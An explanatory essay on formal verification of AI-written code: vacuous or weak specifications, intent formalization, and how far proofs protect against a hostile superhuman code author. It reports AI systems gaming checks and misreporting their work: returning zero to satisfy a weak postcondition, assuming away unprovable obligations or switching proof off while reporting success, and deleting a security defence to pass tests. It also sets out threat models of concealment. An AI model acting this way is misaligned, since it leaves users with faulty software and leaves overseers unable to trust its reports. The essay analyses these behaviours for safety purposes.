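Two specifications are equivalent if every program satisfies one if and only if it satisfies the other. If no program satisfies either, both sides of this statement are always false, so the equivalence holds however different the specifications are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications separately for each input, or showing that some program satisfies each of them.

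People can compare a specification with what they want, which isn't written in any file. Someone who sees that a program gives [2, 2] as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] can immediately say whether that is right. People are worse at noticing that a condition is always true. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that a verified smart contract already in use allowed double spending. Manual inspection had missed that part of the specification was vacuous.

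### Intent formalization

Lahiri proposes combining these methods in a research programme he calls *intent formalization*. Software would translate an informal request into formal conditions that a machine can check. These conditions could be a few tests, assertions that the program checks as it runs, or a full specification for a verifier. In some fields, they could be written in a special-purpose language from which a tool generates the program. The 3DGen system has already produced verified parsers for 20 network formats this way from the published standards.

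He argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so the software should ask few questions and choose them well. His group's tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. The question about shared elements is one of its examples. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent when they used TiCoder.

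The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the result is plausible because a concrete output is much easier to judge than a formula. For larger programs, the approach is still mostly a plan. Lahiri lists side effects, concurrency and changes to existing code among the unsolved problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events at unpredictable times. TiCoder also queries users only about inputs on which its candidates disagree, so a misreading of the request shared by all the candidates won't trigger a question.

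### Do independent mistakes coincide?

All these methods compare the specification with something else: a program, a test, an English description, a second specification or a person's answer. If that other thing contains the same mistake, the check succeeds despite it. One can check the tests against the description and the description against an earlier document, but each of these may be wrong as well. The chain of checks ends only with what people want, which they may not have decided.

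Ji and Xu reply that separate mistakes are unlikely to coincide. People write the program, the tests and the specification in different languages and at different times, ideally in different teams. If all three agree, they are probably right.

The CLEVER audit seems to support this. In the two main runs, the three AI systems tried 486 times to specify the 81 flawed problems. A system reproduced the reference's mistake exactly enough to prove the two specifications equivalent in only three cases. This is not surprising, because the human authors mostly made slips in Lean, while Claude mostly left out constraints or misunderstood the problem.

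However, this count leaves out the most worrying cases. If the reference and all the AI systems misread a problem in the same way, the proof of equivalence would succeed and the audit would count the reference as sound. The researchers found one hidden fault, in problem 160, only by inspecting the results by hand. Both specifications used the same faulty helper function, so they agreed.

The English description of Problem 32 misled the AI systems. It asks for a root of a polynomial, and every specification they wrote required an exact one. No program could satisfy those specifications, because the program had to return a fraction and some polynomials have no root that is a fraction. For example, the only real root of x³ + 2 is not a fraction. The human author had avoided the problem by accepting an approximate root.

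Two people are more likely to misread the same requirement when some requirements mislead most readers. Suppose each person misreads about 10 percent of a list of requirements. If their mistakes are independent, they will both misread about 1 percent of the requirements. Now suppose that one requirement in ten is misleading and 90 percent of readers get it wrong, while only 1 percent get any other requirement wrong. Each person still misreads about 10 percent of the requirements, but they now both misread 8.1 percent of them.

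Ji and Xu's reply therefore holds well for slips but much less well for misunderstandings that come from a shared source. HACL*'s code and specification twice shared an error, and a flawed standard like the one for Wi-Fi can introduce the same error into both. A second specification is more useful if its author works from different documents or asks the users directly. If one AI system writes the program, the specification and the tests from the same request, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the program does what people want.

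## Do AI systems exploit weak specifications?

AI systems can misread a request, just as people do. But developers also train them by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, which can teach a system to pass the check without doing the task. This behavior is called *specification gaming*.

If an AI system writes a program that passes verification and is still wrong, there are three possible explanations:

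- *Honest error*: the system attempted the task and made a mistake that the check does not detect.
- *Reward-driven gaming*: the system passed the check by a route that skips the task, because its training or feedback favoured anything that passed. The system need not understand that the route is illegitimate.
- *Deliberate concealment*: the system knows that the program is wrong and acts to keep people from finding out.

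The program may be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how it came about.

### A program that always returns zero

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, used the Dafny verifier to train a small language model with 7 billion parameters. For each task, the model wrote eight programs, and each received a reward:

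```
1.0   the program builds and verifies
0.1   the program builds but does not verify
0     anything else, including any change to the specification
```

Training then made the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above their group's average, and less likely to write programs like the rest. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*. The model trained on 618 programming exercises with Dafny specifications, and Tan measured its progress on 265 others.

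On those 265 tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan summarizes this as a rise from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the figures include partial credit for programs that build but do not verify. The share of programs that verified at the best point was therefore between 53.4 and 58.1 percent.

Tan then read some of the programs. For one task, called Cowbell Packing, the specification amounts to the first two of these lines, and the model wrote the third:

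```
precondition:    the input is valid
postcondition:   result >= 0
program:         result := 0
```

The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it and earns the full reward. The ladder routine that DafnyCert replaced with a constant had the same postcondition. Tan's software compared every submission with the original task to catch models that rewrite the specification, and it rejected commands that switch the verifier off. Neither precaution helped, because the model had not changed the specification.

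Tan found a second pattern in a task about the area of a farm. The specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, a × b − a − b + 1, and the model called it. Tan counts this as exploiting a leak. This is a problem for training because the model gets a reward without working out the answer, but the program is correct for every permitted input.

There is little evidence of how often this happened, because Tan had saved the model's full output for only five of the 265 tasks at each stage of training. In those five, the programs became short and repetitive, and several exploited the specification in one of the two ways. Tan calls the analysis diagnostic rather than exhaustive, and nobody knows how much of the rise to 0.581 came from weak specifications.

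*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the general point with a more controlled experiment. It defines reward hacking as raising the training reward while the true objective falls. Tan recorded only the reward, so the thesis can't show whether the model's real ability fell, stayed the same or rose more slowly. The 2026 experiment trained a model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. In every repetition, training on one of the weakened verifiers produced a lower true score than training on the exact verifier, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

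### Filtering the tasks

Tan addressed the problem by removing bad specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks for how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first experiment.

On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training did much worse. The average reward on tasks held back for testing rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. The difference between 0.581 and 0.097 can't all be attributed to gaming, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new set drew on other collections and required a different output format. With harder tasks, all eight programs in a group often fail, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from.

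Tan next trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and gave it up to four attempts at each task, showing it the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of test tasks it verified rose from 5.4 percent before training to 31.1 percent by the end. Tan presents this as an improvement from 9.7 to 31.1 percent but acknowledges that the comparison is confounded, because the model, the number of attempts and the reward all changed. The error messages seem to have helped little within a task, since 87 of the 90 successes that Tan examined on the test tasks came at the first attempt.

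These results are probably more reliable than those of the first experiment, but a language model's ratings are the only evidence that the remaining specifications are good. Mutation testing or a check for multiple permitted outputs would have been useful.

The zero program is a clear case of gaming, or at least of a reward that favours gaming. Nothing suggests concealment: the program consists of `result := 0`, and its behaviour is obvious from the code.

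### Mistakes in verified security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote much larger programs. The agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote cryptography and network software in SPARK, a part of Ada designed for verification. Its prover, GNATprove, breaks each proof into *obligations*, such as showing that an array index is within bounds. Philipp directed and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, about a tenth of which concerned a hash map that a person had written.

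The number of proofs is misleading because most of them established only weak properties. For some basic routines, such as SHA-3 and AES, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right function. For every network protocol and every algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads of uninitialised memory. Philipp found two serious mistakes in code that had been proved only to be free of run-time errors.

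One was in FrodoKEM, an algorithm for agreeing on a secret key. It comes in several sizes, each with its own number of message bits per coefficient. The agent's encoder always used two, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof obligation and the official test examples for that size, but the examples for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification is better described as missing, because his table lists no functional specification for FrodoKEM.

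The other was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
standard:   HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:      HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

The sign `||` joins strings. The opening handshake still worked because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the most common implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated correctly because both would have made the same swap, so only a test against independently written software could have revealed the error.

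Both look like unintentional errors, since swapping two fields does not make any obligation easier to prove.

With ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, which tells the prover to accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the code and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the command for this purpose, but then used the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from proof in many places. Philipp could not ban this setting outright because some code, such as network socket handling, has to be outside the proof. Enforcement therefore still depends on written instructions and human review.

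This is gaming, because the agent got a passing result by weakening the check rather than by satisfying it. Humans do this too, as when Cryspen's developers admitted modules that their documentation listed as verified. But an agent that works through thousands of proof obligations with little supervision has many more opportunities to do it.

### What 99.1 percent verified can mean

A high rate of successful verification can also be misleading without any gaming. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, repeated an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 percent. The researchers then checked whether each accepted program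 had a postcondition, and whether that postcondition referred to anything in a separately written specification:

| Postcondition | Share of accepted programs |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| Present, but with no reference to the separate specification | 3.4% |
| Refers to the separate specification | 1.9% |

Most of this gap probably comes from the prompt. The example that the model was given to imitate has no postcondition. Instead, it lists expected results in lines like this one, for a routine that doubles a number:

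```
expect double(3) == 6
```

Dafny assumes such a line is true during verification, without proving it, and checks it when the program runs. The model copied the format, so the verifier had little left to prove except that each program was well formed and would stop. The share of programs tied to a separate specification was also between 1.9 and 2.7 percent on two harder sets of problems, which fits this explanation. However, Vempaty and colleagues did not try a different prompt, so they could not separate the original prompt's effect from the model's own tendencies. They blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the model or the earlier method.

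A program may have a good specification even if its postcondition isn't tied to a definition in the separate file. For the doubling routine, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` specifies everything that matters, but it fails the researchers' check because it doesn't refer to such a definition. Conversely, a postcondition that refers to a definition passes even if that definition is true of every number. A program can also be correct without a postcondition. In the same experiment, 92.6 percent of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, so most were probably correct, although nobody had proved it.

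*Verified but Vacuous* also reports results for the researchers' own system, which accepts a component only if its postcondition refers to the separate specification. The researchers used it to produce Rust programs and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48 percent), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82 percent). Weak or wrong specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible. Of the 1,316 programs that passed on the second set, only 535 met a stricter standard, which included checking that the postcondition rejects known wrong answers.

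An early audit of this system found a routine with the postcondition `result >= 0` that returned 0. Tan found the same combination, but Vempaty and colleagues had not trained the model. They had only let it revise its work until the verifier accepted it. Such a program is therefore not enough to show that training caused the behaviour.

### When models write their own specifications

Two further studies suggest that most faults in specifications written by AI systems are honest errors. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a test based on 500 real repairs to Python projects. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a specification for each repair and a program that satisfied it. Between 46 and 61 percent of the specifications passed an audit, depending on which of three verifiers the model used. The most common fault, in 42.5 percent of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour the repair had to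 cover. Only 3.9 percent had contracts that a buggy program could satisfy.

If the model had been trying to make its task trivial, there would probably be many more contracts of that last kind. This is not conclusive, because leaving out a function also saves work. But the model usually wrote correct specifications for the functions it did include, so the omissions look more like a failure to understand the whole problem than an attempt to avoid work.

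*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) compares writing specifications with writing programs. The researchers took 187 competition problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification and asked it to solve them in Python. It solved 153. So in most cases the model could work out what the problem required but failed to express it formally, a failure also common in CLEVER's reference specifications.

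### Training with an audit

Developers who train a model against a verifier can also penalise cheating. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a system that trains models to write specifications and gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that is always false. Otherwise, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

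Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, went further and let an audit overrule the verifier. The model receives a fixed specification and has up to 20 turns to write a program and its proof. The audit compares the specification in the submitted program with the original. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof or skip part of the program, which are the two methods that Philipp's agent used. The scores are:

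| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Statement assumed without proof | −2 or less |

A partial proof's score depends on how many of the original obligations it discharges. The researchers fix the list of obligations in advance, so the model can't raise its score by introducing easy ones.

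The largest model that Ma and colleagues trained has 35 billion parameters. Training raised its success rate on unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. A similar run that rewarded only complete proofs reached 71.0 percent. On unseen tasks from *SWE-Proof*, with correct specifications supplied, the rate rose from 56.3 to 100 percent. These results are slightly inflated because they come from the version of the model that scored best on the test tasks, but the improvement is far too large for that selection to explain.

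In another experiment, the model also had to repair the actual Python project, and the researchers ran tests the model had never seen. It resolved 72.5 percent of the problems, up from 59.6 percent, but 88.1 percent had a complete proof. The proof covers a separate program that represents the required behaviour, so a faulty repair can come with a valid proof.

Before training, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. With training, the figure for the largest model fell almost to zero. Not all of the early failures were attempts to cheat. In one case, the model only had to add proof annotations to a program, but it also rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop, which the rules did not allow. Two turns later, it submitted a file with the whole program missing. The verifier accepted the file because there was nothing to prove, but the audit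 rejected it. The model then restored the original program and completed the proof.

The audit assumes that the given specification is right. Tan's zero program leaves the specification unchanged, contains no forbidden commands and has a complete proof, so it would receive the maximum score of 3. Training of this kind can teach a model not to tamper with the specification, but the model can still exploit a weak one.

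Dealing with that requires a stronger check, which may be impractical to run on every program. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a method for programs that a model writes to pass tests. It runs the stronger check on only some of the programs that pass, starting with groups in which few programs passed. The penalty for cheating also matters. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and two programs in a group of eight pass, both by cheating. If both are caught and score 0, all eight programs have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If they score −1 instead, they fall below the group's average, and training makes them less likely. On one set of programming problems, the method suppressed cheating with about half the strong checks.

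### Did any system hide what it had done?

Philipp's agent comes closest to concealment, because it reported success after suppressing the obligations it could not prove. The report was misleading, but Philipp found the command in plain view in the source code. He does not describe the agent's reasoning, so the agent may have taken "the prover reports no errors" to be the goal. Its switch to another method after the new rule is more worrying, though the rule had forbidden only one command.

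Ma and colleagues published a model's reasoning on an impossible task in DafnyBench. Given two numbers x and y that are more than 2 apart, the program had to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, since 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. The model worked this out and then wrote `assume false`, from which the verifier can deduce anything. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit changed its score from 3 points to −3. In the next turn, the model reasoned at length about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check, but it ran out of space before submitting anything.

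After identifying that it had not solved the problem, the model looked for a way to pass anyway, so this is gaming with some awareness. But it did so openly, writing in a comment in the submitted program that the task was impossible for some inputs and adding, "We use assume to acknowledge this limitation".

AI systems also exploit weak specifications when no proofs are involved. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) discusses programming tasks whose tests researchers had altered to contradict the written description, so that no program that followed the description could pass. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81 percent of these tasks. One agent was supposed to preserve a defence against attackers who try to take over a user's login session. The altered test conflicted with this, so the agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed. This was true, but the agent didn't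 mention deleting the defence, which was what the user most needed to know. The agent's report alone doesn't show whether it meant to mislead anyone.

Establishing deliberate concealment would require evidence of intent, such as reasoning about how to keep a reviewer from noticing a fault, or cheating that occurs only when checks appear to be absent. These studies show many honest errors and several clear cases of gaming, but none provides such evidence. They were also poorly suited to detecting careful concealment, because they relied on tests, pattern searches and human review, and nobody had tried hard to disguise the faults they found.

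Training could make the problem harder to detect. Ma and colleagues chose to audit only the submitted program, not the model's written reasoning. They cite earlier research that found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating teaches it to hide that reasoning and keep cheating.

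## How far could a superhuman code author exploit the gaps?

Nobody has yet caught an AI system deliberately hiding a fault behind a valid proof. But AI systems now write millions of lines of proof that no person reads, and they are quickly getting better at programming. If one of them were hostile and far more capable than the people reviewing its work, how much protection would a proof give?

### The argument in four premises

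Let A be the set of programs that satisfy a given specification, and H the set of programs that would harm the people relying on them. The argument has four premises:

1. A contains more than one program.
2. At least one program in A is also in H.
3. The author can find such a program and prove that it satisfies the specification.
4. The author wants to do so.

If all four are true, the author submits a harmful program and the proof checker accepts it. So reviewers who know only that the checker accepted a program can't conclude that it is safe. They also need to know something about the author or about A.

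A specification almost always allows more than one program. Even if it defines the output for every input, many programs compute that output, by different methods and at different speeds.

Whether any program that passes verification is harmful depends on the specification and the program's surroundings, not on its author's intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro build their case for proof on this point in *Provably safe systems* (2023), writing that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible". If the specification requires a sorted list, no verified program can return an unsorted one, whoever wrote it. But users care about more than order, and a real machine can do things that its formal model leaves out, such as leak secrets through timing. A specification rules out harmful programs only if it excludes every harm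 that a program could do where it actually runs.

A capable author may find it easier to prove that a harmful program satisfies the specification than to find such a program. Because the program does satisfy the specification, an ordinary valid proof is enough. The author can also design the program and its proof together, which is often easier than proving something about existing code. But if the harm requires decrypting a message without the key, for example, finding the program may mean solving a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

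Tegmark and Omohundro are less optimistic about such obstacles. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that, because real computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may well find out how. This is correct if no proof exists, but a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to write, so a failed search for one is much weaker evidence of a flaw. The theorem also applies to a formal description of the machine, so somebody may be able to violate the property on the real machine even if a proof exists.

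The last premise, that the author is hostile, is the least certain. But training can produce some of the same effects without hostility. For example, a small model learned to satisfy a weak specification by returning zero.

### One harmful program in a million

Suppose a specification accepts a trillion programs, a million of which are harmful. An honest author who picks one at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a harmful program, but a hostile author needs only one to exist. The next table shows what happens as people improve the specification.

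| Harmful programs still accepted | Risk with an honest author who picks blindly | Risk with a hostile author who can find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | certain |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | certain |
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | certain |
| 0 | none | none |

A hostile author who tried accepted programs at random would at first need about a million attempts to find a harmful one, which takes 17 minutes at a thousand attempts a second. With 10,000 harmful programs left, the search would take 28 hours, and with one left, about 32 years. A capable author would instead start from the intended harm and work out which accepted program would cause it, so rarity protects users much less than these times suggest.

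In practice, reviewers may not know whether the author is hostile. Let q be the probability that it is, f the risk with an honest author, and s the probability that a hostile author succeeds. The total risk is:

```
risk = (1 - q) * f  +  q * s
```

With q = 1/1000, f = 1/1,000,000 and s = 1, the risk is 0.001001, and the possibility of a hostile author accounts for nearly all of it. Improving the specification until only 10,000 harmful programs remain reduces the risk only to 0.00100001. Finding out whether the author is hostile, or excluding every harmful program, would help far more.

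Real honest authors aim at the intended behaviour rather than picking a program blindly. This usually makes harm less likely, but they also share misunderstandings with whoever wrote the specification. So f has to come from experience with real developers, not from counting programs.

### What defect rates from honest developers show

Much of that experience is encouraging, because the verified parts of seL4 and CompCert have very good records. But those records come from people trying to write correct programs, so they are little evidence of how often someone trying to write a harmful one would fail.

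Fonseca and colleagues attributed the absence of protocol bugs in verified systems to redundancy, because a fault gets through only if a mistake in the code coincides with a mistake in the specification or tools. Suppose that specifications omit a requirement 10 percent of the time and honest programmers violate it 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, they coincide 0.1 percent of the time. A hostile programmer reads the specification first and violates the requirement whenever it is missing, so the same verification process lets violations through 10 percent of the time, a hundred times as often.

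The same reasoning applies to proof checkers. An honest author is very unlikely to write a false proof that happens to trigger a bug in the checker, but a hostile author can search for such a proof. Monniaux and Boulmé's relaxed view of bugs in Coq depended on nobody in the project doing this.

Estimates of how well a model fits reality have this problem too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple formula. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with at least this probability:

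```
(1 - ε)^n
```

For ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 90 percent. But ε has to hold for the steps the system actually takes. If engineers estimated it by watching ordinary operation, a hostile system could deliberately seek out the one situation in ten thousand where the model is wrong.

Testing is even weaker against a hostile author. A program that misbehaves on only one of 2¹²⁸ inputs will pass any practical number of random tests. A proof covers that input too, so the program can misbehave there only if the specification allows it. Proof therefore has a larger advantage over testing against hostile authors than against honest ones, though it doesn't make hostile authors' code safe.

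### Two human precedents

A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with an older one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that a hostile author could alter a compiler's machine code so that it added a backdoor to other programs and passed the alteration on to new versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code, because the source of both the compiler and those programs would be clean.

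Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Thompson added that no amount of source-level verification would help. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that it is free of Trojan horses.

According to the notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson carried out the attack inside his own organisation. An ordinary bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself. Colleagues noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which removed the backdoor without their intending it. Reviewers can't expect a superhuman author to leave that kind of bug.

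The recent binary proofs address part of Thompson's argument, because a binary containing a compiler backdoor that violates the specification cannot be validly proved to meet it. But Thompson said he could also have put the backdoor in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and a binary proof assumes that the processor works correctly.

The proof checker is also a compiled program, so an altered compiler could make it accept false proofs. Running several checkers built with different compilers makes this much harder. David A. Wheeler's defence against Thompson's attack uses a similar idea. A second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting compiler then compiles the same source, and any difference between its output and the suspect compiler shows that something is wrong.

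The Underhanded C Contest shows that many programmers can write deceptive code. Scott Craver, a computer security expert, started it in 2005, according to Binghamton University. Contestants write innocent-looking C code that solves a simple task but secretly does something malicious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored the 2015 contest, which had a first prize of $1,000. The task concerned the monitoring of nuclear arms agreements, where one country may have to rely on software that another helped to write. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reported more than 40 entries, all of high quality.

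The contest doesn't show how often such code would pass a real review, because people chose to enter and the judges knew that every program was malicious. It also tested human readers rather than proofs, and a full specification of the task would probably have excluded any program whose trick changed the results.

### What determines the author's freedom

What a hostile author can do depends mainly on how fully the specification determines the outputs, who writes the specification, how much of the environment the model includes, and what the program can access when it runs. The table compares three kinds of program.

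| | Sorting routine | Kernel | Agent acting in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | One for each list of whole numbers | Many choices left open | Hardly anything fixed |
| Specification | Two lines that any programmer can check | Thousands of lines that specialists can check | No agreed definition of harm |
| Environment to model | The list | Processor, memory and devices | People, markets, living things, other software |
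| Reach | Only its caller, if isolated | Everything on the machine | Whatever it can contact, pay or persuade |

Even if a specification completely defines a sorting routine's output, a hostile author could write the routine to run slowly, fill the memory or, if the programming language permits it, send the list to a stranger. Users can prevent most of this by running the routine without access to files or networks, limiting its time and memory, and releasing the result at a fixed moment. The author can then do little more than make the routine fail.

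A hostile kernel developer might not need a gap in the specification. seL4's assembly and boot code, for example, run with full privileges although no proof covers them. The developer could put almost anything there, so users would need a proof that covered this code or somebody else to write it. In the verified part, integrity and confidentiality theorems greatly limit the developer's freedom, because they exclude whole classes of harm however the kernel otherwise behaves. These theorems cover only harms that the model can express.

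An agent that sends messages, buys things or controls machines is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the world that the specification would need a very detailed model of it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. Developers could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, but such substitutes often become unreliable once somebody optimises for them (*Goodhart's law*). Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that specifications may have to be highly accurate for systems that are good at planning.

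Keles compares ordinary software to the parts of a car. A database is like the engine, which has a precise job, while a user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

It is also easier to prove that a program resists attack than to prove that it can't harm other systems. A proof that nobody can break into a server requires the server's code and a model of the messages it may receive. A proof that the server can't damage any other computer would require knowing the flaws of every computer it can contact, including undiscovered ones.

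### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want all powerful AI to consist of *proof-carrying code*, programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesizers would not operate without such a proof. AI systems could write the programs and proofs, but not the proof checker. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them include everything they want. This division of labour is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker only 300 lines long. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

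Tegmark and Omohundro give computer security as an example in which the specification is quite easy to write: nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This seems too optimistic, because in a Meltdown attack an ordinary program reads the kernel's memory without logging in as anyone else. A specification about logging in would not rule that out, and a broader one would need a model of how the processor leaks data. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs to cover the hardware, but that makes the task much larger.

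Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more flexible version. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where feasible.

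In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification will provide guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered only software faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80 percent. Removing the software risk still helps an honest engineer, but a hostile author would exploit whatever nobody had modelled.

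Dickson also thinks some models are far out of reach, such as one that could predict from first principles whether a new piece of DNA would harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the essay objected that nobody had proposed making such predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower claim.

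The objection is fair, but the narrower guarantee helps least against the most capable adversary. A machine that refuses everything on a list of known dangers would stop people who rely on published knowledge, but not necessarily an author who could design something new. Recognising new dangers requires the kind of prediction that Dickson considers infeasible. The narrower guarantee is still worth having because most people who might misuse such a machine are not superhuman.

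Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. For example, a model can allow people to behave in any of a large set of ways and require the system to be safe whatever they do. This works, but it can rule out useful systems. If pedestrians in the model can do anything, a car can be proved never to hit one only if it never moves.

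They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Even if that is true, it may not help the reviewers, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't read, and a hostile AI asked to write it down could leave something out.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a formal model to an informal argument, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee is strong.

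Future discoveries in physics are probably a smaller problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a safety proof could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Row-hammer and Spectre lend this some support, because neither attack needed new physics. They relied on known physical effects or processor behaviour that people had left out of their models. Such omissions are more worrying, since a superhuman author would presumably notice more of them than the reviewers would.

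Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to cause human extinction, writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people reviewing an AI's output can't tell whether its effects will be good, because the output acts through a world they only partly understand. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could follow every part of the drawing and still not know why cold air comes out. He adds that if people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

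A proof answers this argument, but only for the property it establishes. People can know that a verified sorting routine sorts without understanding how it works. Yudkowsky also allows that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human in a very simple domain, such as tic-tac-toe. But someone still has to understand the specification and the model well enough to know that they cover the effects that matter, and Yudkowsky says people can't do this for an agent acting in the world.

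Like their critics, Tegmark and Omohundro expect malicious AI to find and exploit any vulnerability that no proof excludes. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can write specifications and models that exclude all serious harm.

Later developments have supported each side on a different point. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than people, and in 2026 it did. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* forecast that AI would speed up verification by only three to ten times over the next few years, which already looks much too low. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with models and specifications. AlphaProof Code is a partial exception, because an AI agent wrote its specifications with human guidance, but its subject was a well-studied messaging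 protocol.

None of the recent binary proofs specifies harm in the wider world. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that AI can help people formalise what they want, but they first have to know what that is. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a position between the two camps. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

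### Specifications and outputs that the author cannot choose

The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the program's author write the specification. Otherwise, a hostile author can create a gap and exploit it. For Lean proofs, comparator can enforce this separation once people have approved the specification.

An independent specification may still contain gaps, and the code author can read it to look for them. Half of the reference specifications in the CLEVER audit were faulty, although people had written them without hostile intent. A specification may also be less independent than it looks, because an AI model that helps people write it and then writes the program can influence both.

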